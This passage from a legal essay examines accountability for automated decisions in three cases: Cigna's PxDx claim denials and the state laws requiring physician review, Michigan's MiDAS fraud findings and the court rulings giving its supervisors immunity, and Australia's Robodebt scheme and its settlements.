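- He allowed two of those three patients to continue under California law. The third, Randall Rentsch, had sued too late for that claim.

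The second ruling matters most for human oversight. Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used PxDx to approve or deny claims. The judge rejected a reading under which software could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also thought that a doctor who spends an average of 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the software. The Amsterdam court took a similar view of Uber's symbolic checks, but Uber had to show that its checks were real, while the American judge was only assuming the patients' allegations were true.

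The claim under California law survived because the judge concluded that the state's requirement for a doctor fell under ERISA's exception for state laws that regulate insurance. The requirement applies specifically to health plans. It also affects which policies insurers can offer, since they cannot sell a cheaper one under which software decides alone.

These claims depend heavily on whether patients knew that software was involved. A Cigna medical officer stated that patients receive a separate letter when PxDx leads to a denial, and the other three patients had received none. They suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but had no evidence. Rentsch, by contrast, had received a denial letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, so a court could expect him to have acted on it, although he says he learned what the system did only from ProPublica's 2023 article.

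The patients continued the lawsuit without the dismissed claims. By August 2026, only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as named plaintiffs. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and was sharing its witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to request class certification, and the court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

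Even if the plaintiffs win, they may not receive much money. The judge confirmed that he could order Cigna to change how it handles claims, which could protect many more people than a successful appeal over one ultrasound bill. He did not decide whether the plaintiffs could recover anything else for the breach of the plans' terms.

### Why patients rarely sue the reviewing doctor

Doctors can be liable for malpractice to the patients they treat. An insurer's medical director has never met the patient and decides about payment. A court may conclude that without a treatment relationship the director owes the patient no duty of care. Mr Jones's claim against the British benefits officer failed because the officer owed him no such duty.

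Courts do not always accept that argument. In *King v. CompPartners*, which did not involve an algorithm, a California man sued a doctor who had refused to approve more of his anxiety drug under a workers' compensation scheme. The man had stopped taking the drug abruptly and suffered seizures. An appeal court held that the doctor owed him a duty of care even though they had never met. But in 2018 the California Supreme Court ruled that he had to use the compensation scheme's own remedies, so his malpractice claim failed.

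Even if a patient with an employer plan persuaded a court that the reviewing doctor owed them a duty, ERISA could still preempt a claim that the doctor wrongly denied coverage, as it did the claims in *Davila*.

The complaint against UnitedHealth includes 50 unnamed defendants, whom the patients' lawyers say they will identify later. UnitedHealth objects that federal procedure does not allow this. The lawyers could try to add individual doctors now that they have some names, but they have a stronger reason to pursue the company, which made the contractual promise and can pay.

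A state medical board could discipline a reviewer even if nobody claimed damages. In 1997, an Arizona appeals court held that the state's board had authority over an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve a gallbladder operation, because his decision was a medical one. The rulings in the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases mention no disciplinary proceedings against the doctors who signed the denials. A board would need the insurer's records to investigate, since a patient may not know which doctor signed the denial.

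### California's SB 1120 and later state laws

California responded to the use of AI in insurance decisions with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on 1 January 2025. The act covers software that health plans and insurers use to review whether care is medically necessary. The software must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely only on group data. It may not deny, delay or change care on medical grounds.

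Under SB 1120, a licensed physician or another competent health professional has to make the decision to deny care. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The older rule in the Cigna case was less specific, stating who could deny care but not what they had to consider. A medical director who signs a batch of denials without opening the files does not meet SB 1120's requirements for making the decision.

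Other states have adopted similar rules:

| State | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2025 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make any part of a decision to deny care |
| Maryland | October 2025 | AI may not replace the health care provider's role in the decision, or itself deny, delay or change care |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care on medical grounds |
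| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each medical denial individually and use independent judgement |

Under Nebraska's wording, an insurer might argue that a doctor's brief look at a file means AI was not the sole basis for the denial. Arizona's rule makes that argument harder because it sets out what the doctor must do. None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, so regulators will have to decide from the records whether a doctor who spent 30 seconds on a file exercised any judgement.

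Insurers face the main risk of punishment under the laws. California's regulators can fine a health plan, but the fines do not go to the patient. A wilful violation of the state's health plan law is also a crime. SB 1120 adds no separate penalty for the doctor who signs a denial.

SB 1120 and the four later laws do not give patients a new right to sue. A Californian may be able to rely on SB 1120 in an unfair competition claim, as the Cigna plaintiffs did with the older rule, but unfair competition law provides court orders and the return of money rather than damages for injury. A separate California law makes health plans liable when careless denials cause substantial harm, but after *Davila* it is of little use to people with employer plans.

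Many patients fall outside these state laws. ERISA prevents states from applying their insurance rules to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and more than half of workers with employer coverage are in such plans. The Medicare Act excludes Medicare Advantage patients like Gene Lokken from the state laws, so they have to depend on the federal rules.

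## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and the immunity of its supervisors

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to accuse people of unemployment fraud, find them guilty and collect the penalties, often without any employee looking at the case. The software was called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Since few findings had a human overseer who could be blamed, claimants sued the managers responsible for the system. In 2023, a federal appeals court gave the last two managers immunity from damages, partly because the claimants could have appealed. In a separate case in the state courts, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million.

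### How MiDAS found fraud

Judge Batchelder describes the process in her dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023). An investigation usually began when a former employer objected to a claim or when MiDAS found a mismatch between a person's benefits and their recorded wages. The software searched the previous six years, so many of the people it flagged had stopped claiming benefits long before.

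MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that did not explain what the agency suspected. It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, but MiDAS ignored the answer "no". It also asked why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, and offered eight answers. The choice decided the case:

- MiDAS found fraud if the person answered that they needed the money, or that someone else had filed the claim or reported for them.
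- It found an honest mistake, which meant repaying the benefits, if they chose one of four answers about misunderstandings or the timing of their pay.
- It took the case out of the automatic process if they chose "Other".
- It found fraud if they did not reply in time. The form gave them ten days.

None of the available answers let people say that they had met the conditions for the benefit. They could add a written explanation, but MiDAS ignored it unless they had chosen "Other". The US Department of Labor later found that most of the automatic fraud findings came after people had failed to reply.

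In December 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* that fraud requires intent and that MiDAS had no means of establishing it. The software nevertheless sent claimants notices that they had intentionally misled the agency. They had 30 days to appeal. After that, they owed the benefits, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest of 1 per cent a month. If they did not pay, the agency intercepted their tax refunds and took money from their wages.

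Michigan's Auditor General reportedly reviewed 22,427 automatic findings and concluded that 93 per cent involved no fraud, a figure that has since been disputed. According to the state's evidence, MiDAS played a part in 67,740 fraud findings. The plaintiffs argued that at least half were wrong.

### How $1,300 in March became $100 a week in January

The dissent includes an invented example of how MiDAS could mistake an honest claimant for a fraudulent one. Mary Doe receives unemployment benefits in January, then starts a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS divides her total income for the quarter by 13 weeks and treats her as having earned $100 in every week from January to March. Her truthful reports of no earnings in January now look false.

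Suppose she received $400 in benefits and MiDAS flags them four years later. By Batchelder's calculation, she owes $3,232:

- $400 to repay the benefits
- $1,600 as a penalty of four times that amount
- $1,232 in interest on the $2,000, at 1 per cent a month compounded daily

The district court describes a lower penalty, twice the benefits, for amounts under $500. With that penalty, she would owe about $1,940, still almost five times a benefit she was entitled to.

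Averaging gives the right weekly figure only if someone earned the same amount every week. A payslip showing when Mary Doe started work would have exposed the error. Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake with annual income.

Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, appears to be a real example. The agency decided that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in the spring of 2014. It demanded that she repay $362 for each week, a total of $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824.

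### Employees who applied the same rules

Agency employees took part in some cases. MiDAS's records showed the word "batch" beside each step the software completed and an employee's name beside the others. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff. But "batch" appeared beside the decisive steps, which took only seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In the case of a third plaintiff, Michelle Davison, employees' names appeared beside almost every step.

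Employees applied the same "logic trees" as the software, so it made little difference who completed the steps. If someone failed to reply, the rules required a finding of fraud. Employees who must follow such a rule have no real power to change the decision, so they are not what Laux calls first-degree overseers.

CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised the agency, had suggested a different process in which MiDAS would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. Each case would have had an overseer, but disagreeing with the software would have taken more work than agreeing with it.

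### Qualified immunity and the 2019 ruling

In 2017, Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants sued three companies and nineteen agency employees, hoping to represent everyone MiDAS had wrongly accused. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, lists the employees by name. The plaintiffs' most important claim was that the defendants had deprived them of property without due process, which generally requires notice and an opportunity to be heard.

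The plaintiffs sued under Section 1983, a federal law that allows claims against people who violate constitutional rights while exercising state power. The law does not allow damages against the state itself, so the plaintiffs had to sue individuals or companies. They alleged that the managers had set up the system, run it or enforced its findings, not that the managers had personally decided the plaintiffs' cases.

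The managers relied on qualified immunity. To overcome it, a plaintiff has to succeed at both steps of a test:

1. The official's conduct violated a constitutional right.
2. The right was clearly established at the time, so that a reasonable official would have known that the conduct was unlawful.

A court can take the two steps in either order, and the official is immune if the plaintiff fails either. The plaintiff does not need an earlier case with identical facts, but existing decisions must have put the question "beyond debate".

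Six managers asked the courts to dismiss the claims against them before either side had gathered evidence, so the judges took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. The complaint alleged that MiDAS ended people's right to benefits as soon as it found fraud, and that most of them learned of the finding too late to appeal. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that these allegations satisfied both steps of the immunity test.

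On the second step, the court relied partly on *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 Supreme Court decision that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. The managers objected that no earlier case had dealt with a faulty computer system. The court replied that accepting this objection would let officials violate the constitution with impunity whenever they adopted a new technology. It also observed that "MiDAS did not create itself" and rejected the argument that the software, rather than the managers, had caused the harm.

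The managers pointed out that claimants could appeal. The court considered this irrelevant, because an appeal after the loss cannot make up for an established procedure that takes people's property first. But it granted the managers immunity from two other constitutional claims and warned the plaintiffs that they would later need evidence of what each manager had done.

### From a class action to four plaintiffs

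In December 2020, District Judge David Lawson refused to let the plaintiffs represent a class. He reasoned that whether a notice was adequate depended partly on whether the person had received it, which the court would have to examine person by person. Suzette Heathcote, whom MiDAS had flagged through income averaging, then tried to join the lawsuit and revive the class action. The courts held that she had waited too long, because nearly four years had passed since the case began.

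In March 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed one plaintiff's claims because he had suffered no constitutional injury. It also dismissed the claims against three managers who worked on debt collection or bankruptcies, because the evidence did not show that they had approved the disputed policies or forms.

Two managers remained. Sharon Moffett-Massey had directed the agency from April 2014 to January 2017. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director, had led the group responsible for its policies and procedures. Four plaintiffs were left to pursue them, and by their own accounts they had all learned of their debts late:

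| Plaintiff | Approximate debt | How she learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Patti Jo Cahoo | $35,000 | From her credit report, while preparing for bankruptcy |
| Kristen Mendyk | $33,000 | When she applied for benefits again, about three years later |
| Khadija Cole | $24,000 | From a statement of debt, more than a year later |
| Michelle Davison | $7,000 | When the agency intercepted her tax refund |

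The evidence was less one-sided than the complaint. Cahoo had chosen to receive notices electronically, but admitted deleting emails from the agency and not reading the letters in her online account. Mendyk and Cole had admitted fraud in agreements with the agency during their bankruptcies, although Mendyk maintained that she had misreported her wages by mistake. The agency had sent Davison's first notice to an old address and received it back as undeliverable, and she later won a late appeal.

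### Why the supervisors won in 2023

Judge Lawson had ruled that a jury should decide whether Moffett-Massey and Geskey were liable. In June 2023, the Sixth Circuit reversed his ruling by two votes to one. Chief Judge Sutton, writing for the majority, did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional or whether the two supervisors were responsible for them. The plaintiffs lost because any right the supervisors may have violated was not clearly established.

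The result changed mainly because of when the plaintiffs lost money or benefits. None of the four was still receiving the benefits in question when the agency accused her of fraud, so MiDAS had not cut off any payments. The agency issued notices and allowed 30 days for an appeal, then took the plaintiffs' money or refused them new benefits months or years later. These four therefore had a chance to object before they lost anything, while the 2019 ruling concerned people who lost benefits without that chance.

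This difference meant that *Goldberg* no longer settled the question. The plaintiffs needed a precedent ruling against a vague questionnaire even when more detailed notices and several levels of appeal followed it, but could not find one. Some earlier decisions favoured the supervisors. In one, the same court had accepted notices that might have been misleading because they offered a hearing and gave a phone number for more information.

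MiDAS's notices also gave a phone number, but state auditors found that the agency had left over 90 per cent of calls to it unanswered. The majority did not count this against the two supervisors because Section 1983 does not make supervisors liable for other people's acts, and nobody had produced evidence linking either of them to the phone lines. The judges thought the plaintiffs had a better argument about the returned mail, since the Supreme Court had already required officials in a tax case to follow up a returned notice. But that argument could only succeed against whoever was responsible for the mail, and nobody had produced evidence linking either supervisor to it.

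The majority agreed that software should not make findings about a person's intent, and that MiDAS's way of averaging income made no sense. But it denied that its ruling rewarded the use of new technology, and wrote that it would have decided the case the same way if employees had done everything by hand.

### Judge Batchelder's dissent

Batchelder thought the plaintiffs had instead lost their property when the agency issued its finding, which disqualified them from future benefits and imposed the debt. People can sue under Section 1983 without first using a state's appeals or waiting for the state to collect, so she reasoned that the injury was already complete. The later appeal could not count as a hearing before the loss, so the only process the plaintiffs had received by then was the questionnaire.

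On this view, the law had been clear for decades that a state taking property through an established procedure must first give notice and a hearing, and that the notice must set out the accusation in detail. Judge Lawson had found that the questionnaire fell far short of this. Batchelder considered the appeals court bound by Lawson's assessment of the evidence at this stage, even if a jury might later disagree.

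She also thought there was enough evidence against each supervisor for a trial. Moffett-Massey's name appeared on the forms under the words "authorized by". Moffett-Massey had testified that the agency already knew the forms might be deficient when she became director, and there was no sign that she had changed them. She switched off the automatic findings in August 2015. When the Department of Labor warned her the next month that an automated system may not determine fraud, she replied that her staff had found no such rule.

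Geskey's role was less clear. He testified that he recommended against using the logic trees to find fraud, but the record does not show whether he told Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. He claimed that the forms already existed when he took over the policy group and that he could not change them alone, but a colleague testified that draft forms went to Geskey for approval before they reached the director. Batchelder wanted a jury to decide whom to believe. Qualified immunity does not protect the "plainly incompetent", and she thought the two supervisors were using their own incompetence as an excuse.

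Her account of the timing fits the plaintiffs' experience better. A $35,000 debt on a credit report can do damage before the agency collects any money, and the 2019 ruling had recognised that even a partial or temporary restriction on property, such as a lien, can require due process. The majority is more persuasive on a narrower point, since the second step depends on what earlier cases had settled, and none had settled when a loss occurs in a process like this one. The dispute therefore depends on how closely an earlier case has to match. The supervisors had fair warning if the general rule that a hearing must come before a loss is enough, but not if the rule has to address delayed collection of past benefits.

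### How the right to appeal helped defeat the damages claim

Medicare patients normally have to appeal before suing, but the four plaintiffs did not. Their right to appeal still helped defeat their claim, because the majority counted it among the protections they had received before losing money. In *Jones*, the British benefits case, a statutory appeal meant that the officer owed no duty of care. German law bars claimants who carelessly fail to use a legal remedy. For the Sixth Circuit, it was enough that Michigan law had offered the four women an appeal in time, whether or not they had been careless.

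A claimant could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and finally a state court. According to the dissent, however, thousands of letters came back undelivered, and people who reached a hearing had no information about the case against them. The agency began sending its reasons privately to the judges and stopped giving fraud appeals to some judges who objected. The notices did not mention that people with a good reason could appeal late.

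Appealing on time did not always protect people. In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested by the deadline through its website, but the hearing office sent the matter back to the agency. In June 2015, the agency intercepted his tax refund before resolving his protest. It accepted in September that he had done nothing wrong, and later returned the money.

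The 2023 ruling gives managers some protection from damages if they add an appeal to an automated procedure, even if few people manage to use the appeal. Someone harmed by a faulty appeal process could still sue the people responsible, but would first have to identify them. At Michigan's agency, a form passed through a drafting team, the legal department, Geskey's group and the director. The majority also did not decide whether the forms were unconstitutional, so another supervisor who used similar forms could again argue that no case clearly prohibited them.

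A different lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, filed in 2015, did more to correct the findings. In that case, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the fraud findings it had made while the automatic system was running. This helped people who had missed their appeals, including Davison, who won her appeal after the review. Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

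### The claims against the contractors

The companies could not claim qualified immunity, which does not cover private businesses in this kind of case. FAST Enterprises, which had built MiDAS, and CSG were still defendants in 2021, but the third company, SAS, was no longer part of the case.

FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith and that no law at the time prohibited automatic decisions. Judge Lawson rejected this defence because Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and software is not a representative. He also refused to dismiss the claims for lack of causation, because a contractor can be liable for officials' decisions if they were a foreseeable result of its work.

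The evidence against CSG was mixed. It had recommended income averaging where neither the employer nor the claimant supplied reliable figures, and had urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. It had also helped prepare the specification for a system that could decide cases without staff. But it had recommended a questionnaire that made the suspicion of fraud clear, and the agency ignored that advice. FAST had less influence over policy, but it had agreed to produce form templates that complied with the law. Witnesses disagreed about whether its employees had helped with the wording.

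In 2022, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to reconsider its decision to keep both companies in the case. The claims against them were still pending when the supervisors won in June 2023, and it is unclear how they ended. The supervisors' victory did not end those claims, because a defendant without qualified immunity cannot avoid liability by showing that the law was not clearly established. The companies that had advised the agency and built its software were therefore more exposed to damages than the officials with authority over both.

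### Bauserman and the $20 million settlement

Grant Bauserman had instead sued the agency itself in Michigan's courts, under the state's constitution. He also wanted to represent other people whose money it had seized. The agency argued first that he had sued too late, and then that the constitution did not allow damages.

The first argument depended on when the harm had occurred, a question on which the federal judges later disagreed. Claimants had six months to sue. In 2019, Michigan's Supreme Court held that this period began when the agency took someone's property, not when it issued the fraud finding, so Bauserman's claim could proceed. In the federal case, a similar view of the timing helped the supervisors, because it meant that the notices and the right to appeal came before the loss.

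The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) settled the second argument. By four votes to three, the court held for the first time that people can claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution. They cannot do so if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch already provides a remedy that protects the right at least as well as a lawsuit would.

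The agency pointed to the appeals available under the state's unemployment law. The court held that these were not an adequate remedy because the plaintiffs wanted compensation for the way the agency had used MiDAS to take their property, rather than another decision about their benefits. The appeal system therefore did not protect the state, although it had helped the supervisors avoid damages in the federal case.

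The claimants also no longer had to identify a responsible manager, because the court held that the state is liable for its agents' violations whether or not they were following official policy. The court separately held that governmental immunity is no defence to claims under the state's constitution, according to *Michigan*, the Institute for Justice's guide to such claims.

Justice Viviano, joined by Justice Zahra, objected that only the legislature may create a new right to damages. Justice Clement would have kept an older multi-factor test and refused damages under it. The US Supreme Court has moved closer to Viviano's position on the federal constitution. Weeks before the Michigan ruling, its decision in *Egbert v. Boule* all but ended the power of federal courts to infer damages claims from that constitution, as the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains. Claimants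 in other states cannot assume that their own courts will follow Michigan.

The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not establish that the agency was liable, and the case was settled before a trial could decide that question. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that Michigan's Court of Claims approved the settlement in January 2024. About 3,000 people were to share $20 million, an average of roughly $6,700 each before deducting any legal costs. The state had already repaid money it had wrongly collected, so the settlement also compensated people for harms that followed from the accusations, such as lost homes and damaged credit.

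Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, so the settlement reached fewer than one in ten of them. The six-month limit probably explains part of the difference. The state paid the settlement, and neither Moffett-Massey nor Geskey had to pay damages in either case.

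## Australia's Robodebt scheme and claims of misfeasance in public office

Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, Australia's federal government, the Commonwealth, used automated income averaging to demand money from current and former welfare recipients, many of whom did not owe it. Some people won appeals against their debts, but the scheme continued. Claimants in a class action eventually accused senior officials of misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully. In 2025, the Commonwealth agreed to settle that claim and pay the compensation itself. A judge approved the settlement in June 2026, and the claim never went to trial.

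### The human check that Robodebt removed

Benefits in Australia depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the earnings people had reported with their income in tax records. Its software spread the tax-record income evenly over the fortnights, much as MiDAS did with quarterly wages in Michigan. If the figures differed, the department sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update the tax data. If the person did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the department calculated a debt based on the average.

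In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court states that the Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly $2,000 each, partly by taking tax refunds and deducting money from later benefits.

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer investigated each discrepancy by hand, looking for other evidence of the person's income and averaging income only as a last resort. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, puts the department's capacity at fewer than 30,000 such investigations a year. The new plan called for about 867,000 in three years, or 289,000 a year. The department did not have the staff to check that many cases, and the $1.2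 billion it expected to save depended on averaging income automatically whenever someone failed to respond.

In a 2015 pilot, before the software was ready, employees still handled the cases, but they applied the average to everyone who did not respond. By July, 60 per cent of the people contacted had not responded. Like the Michigan employees who followed MiDAS's logic trees, these employees took part in the decisions without checking them.

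Robodebt in effect made recipients do the investigating that officers had previously done. Some debts concerned income from as far back as 2010, and people often struggled to obtain old bank statements or payslips from former employers.

### Tribunal rulings without general effect

People could ask the department to review a debt and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy counted about 29 decisions up to 30 May 2017 in which the tribunal rejected averaged tax data as a basis for a debt, but the scheme ran for another two and a half years after that date.

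Each ruling decided one person's debt and, unlike a court precedent, did not bind the department in other cases. Most social security rulings at the tribunal's first level were unpublished, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. The 29 decisions covered roughly one in 15,000 of the people from whom the Commonwealth claimed money.

The department neither changed its method nor appealed to a court for a general ruling on whether averaging was lawful. Murphy thought that either step could have prevented the hardship that followed. The department also had much less to lose by accepting occasional defeats than by risking a judgment against the whole scheme. Meta's 210 reversals in the Colombian cartoon case did not fix the source of the error either, but the company eventually corrected it once the Oversight Board took up the case.

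A second check failed in April 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The Ombudsman had examined it after heavy public criticism, but officials had withheld legal advice suggesting otherwise. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded in its July 2023 report, which Beach quotes, that Robodebt's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" had been apparent by the start of 2017. The Commission said the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then.

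The scheme ended in late 2019. In September, the Commonwealth's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. On 27 November, in the test case *Amato*, the Commonwealth agreed to a Federal Court declaration that one woman's averaged debt was invalid. It later cancelled the other averaged debts and promised refunds.

### The 2019 lawsuit and the $112 million settlement

Katherine Prygodicz and other recipients had started a class action eight days before the *Amato* declaration. They sued only the Commonwealth, for unjust enrichment and negligence.

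In a claim for unjust enrichment, the claimant seeks to recover money that the defendant has no right to keep. The claimants had to show that the Commonwealth had received the money at their expense and that keeping it would be unjust, but not that any official was careless or dishonest. The Commonwealth admitted that averaging alone was not a legal basis for the debts, and Murphy thought that people who had repaid such debts had good prospects. The Commonwealth argued that it could keep a person's money if they turned out to owe it for another reason, but he considered this defence weak.

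By December 2020, the Commonwealth had refunded $707.9 million, so the remaining dispute was mostly about interest. Murphy thought a court would apply a rate close to 5.5 per cent, at which interest on $2,000 held for two years would come to $220. He estimated that interest for everyone together would likely total between $40 million and $119 million. The parties settled on the first day of the trial, in November 2020, for $112 million including legal costs. Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021 and called it very favourable.

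The negligence claim could have covered harms beyond lost interest, including stress and stigma, but Murphy considered it weak. He doubted that the Commonwealth owed recipients a duty of care. Earlier Australian judges had reasoned, much like the Court of Appeal in *Jones*, that the extensive system of reviews ruled out such a duty. That argument is less convincing here, because the department had continued the scheme after losing cases in that system. The claim for distress was also weak, because it did not allege psychiatric illness.

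The claimants also sought exemplary damages, which punish a defendant for outrageous conduct, alleging that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Murphy accepted that they should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they "actually knew" it was unlawful. He wrote that, given a choice between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. Neither side planned to call the ministers or officials as witnesses, so the claimants had only documents to rely on. Australian law also requires a court to consider how serious an allegation is before finding it proved.

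### The documents that reopened the case

The Royal Commission began work in August 2022, after a change of government. It received more than 958,000 documents from the Commonwealth and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The claimants' lawyers had not seen many of these documents when they settled.

The documents showed that officials had received warnings before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The responsible ministers were briefed in February 2015 that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that the two departments should develop the necessary changes.

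By March, the proposal prepared for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It said that no legislation was needed and that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Cabinet approved the scheme without the legal change.

In September 2024, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, two members of the original class, asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They argued that the new evidence supported a claim for misfeasance and that the court would not have approved $112 million if it had known of that evidence. The parties reached a new agreement through mediation in July 2025, a month before the appeal was due to be heard.

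### Testing the elements of misfeasance

Beach set out what the claimants would have had to prove at a trial:

1. An official did something beyond their legal power.
2. The official did it while purporting to carry out public duties.
3. The official knew that the act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The official also intended harm, knew that harm was likely or consciously disregarded the risk.
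4. The act caused the claimant damage.

He listed five offices whose holders had allegedly committed the wrong. Four were in Human Services: the secretary (the head of the department), a deputy secretary, the general manager for business integrity and the chief counsel. The fifth was a deputy secretary of Social Services. He did not name the holders or assess the evidence against each of them.

The claimants could easily have shown that all five officials were carrying out public duties, since their jobs were to design, run and advise on benefit programmes. The Commonwealth plainly had no power to raise the debts. But the software raised most of them, so the claimants would have had to connect those debts with what each official did to create or continue the scheme.

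That connection would also have mattered in proving damage. Someone who repaid $2,000 they did not owe had clearly suffered a loss. But a lawyer who failed to warn the department could reply that the department would have continued the scheme anyway, as it did after the tribunal rulings. An official who became involved only after 2015 could not have caused the first debts.

The main dispute would have been about state of mind. The anti-corruption commission's evidence about people who held these posts shows how differently the claim might have gone for each:

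- **General manager, Human Services.** Mark Withnell knew that automatic averaging was central to the plan and that Social Services thought it needed legislation. He even testified that he had always considered it unlawful without a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission doubted this admission, because his messages after 26 February 2015 suggested that he believed the scheme was legal.
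- **Deputy secretary, Human Services.** Malisa Golightly pressed hard for the scheme. Her later correspondence suggested that she honestly saw no difference between automatic averaging and the officers' old last resort.
- **Secretary, Human Services.** The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell had stopped staff from answering a request for legal advice in January 2017 to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman. That would be strong evidence of knowledge, but the anti-corruption commission later concluded that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.
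- **Chief counsel, Human Services.** The Royal Commission found that Annette Musolino had dishonestly refrained from advising in 2017 that averaging was unlawful, because she expected executives not to want that advice. The anti-corruption commission cleared her of corrupt conduct too.
- **Deputy secretary, Social Services.** Serena Wilson knew by March 2017 that Human Services was using the kind of averaging her own department had rejected as unlawful in 2015. But in January 2017 she had received new legal advice that averaging was lawful as a last resort. The Royal Commission considered that advice wrong and the result of pressure on the lawyer who wrote it.

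The anti-corruption commission applied a different test, so its conclusions would not have decided a misfeasance claim. Still, its treatment of Withnell shows why knowledge is hard to prove. An official who warns colleagues that a plan is illegal leaves a record, but one who keeps quiet may have hidden a doubt or never had one. Even Withnell's testimony did not settle what he had believed ten years earlier.

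Ignorance of the law can also protect an official, because an honest mistake about the law is not misfeasance, however incompetent. Plain incompetence is therefore a better defence to misfeasance than it is under American qualified immunity. The commission found that Golightly, Withnell and two of his subordinates did not properly understand the rules on fortnightly income and relied on what the department had always done.

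Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge, and Beach thought the case was stronger from 2017 onwards, when the problems were widely known. The tribunal rulings had not stopped the scheme, but they could have helped the claimants prove recklessness. An official who had read several of them and taken no legal advice would struggle to claim an honest belief that averaging was lawful. The claimants would have had to show that the particular official knew about the rulings.

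### Why the Commonwealth would pay

Beach expected that holding the Commonwealth responsible would have been "smooth sailing" if the claimants had proved misfeasance by even one of these officials. The officials were Commonwealth employees acting in the course of their jobs, so the Commonwealth would have been vicariously liable. Ministers and Cabinet had approved the programme, and the money went to the Commonwealth. The claimants could also have argued that the officials were the Commonwealth's agents, which would make their acts its own.

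Suing the employer therefore gave claimants a defendant that could pay hundreds of millions of dollars, but they still had to prove what an individual had known. The unjust enrichment claim did not require this proof, but it offered little beyond refunds and interest.

Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. In the same judgment, he set aside the 2021 settlement orders and allowed the claimants to add misfeasance to their lawsuit, because part of the compensation was for that claim. He commented on the strength of the misfeasance claim to help judge whether the settlement was fair, and his comments are not findings against the officials. The Commonwealth admitted no liability, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*.

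The Commonwealth agreed to pay up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million. The new amount includes $475 million for compensation, up to $60 million for running the payment scheme and up to $13.5 million for legal costs. The company that financed the appeal asked for $71.25 million of the compensation, and Beach allowed it $35 million.

What people receive depends on what happened to them:

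| Claimant's situation | Payment available |
|---|---|
| Repaid some or all of an averaged debt that they did not owe | $1,750 without further proof, or an individual assessment |
| Repaid nothing, or repaid no more than they turned out to owe | $1,000 if they prove that the averaged debt caused them another loss, or an individual assessment |
| Psychiatric illness or other personal injury | Up to $50,000 after an individual assessment |
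| Psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, to which a Robodebt contributed | Individual assessment only |
| Sent payslips or other records after a first letter and never had an averaged debt | Nothing |

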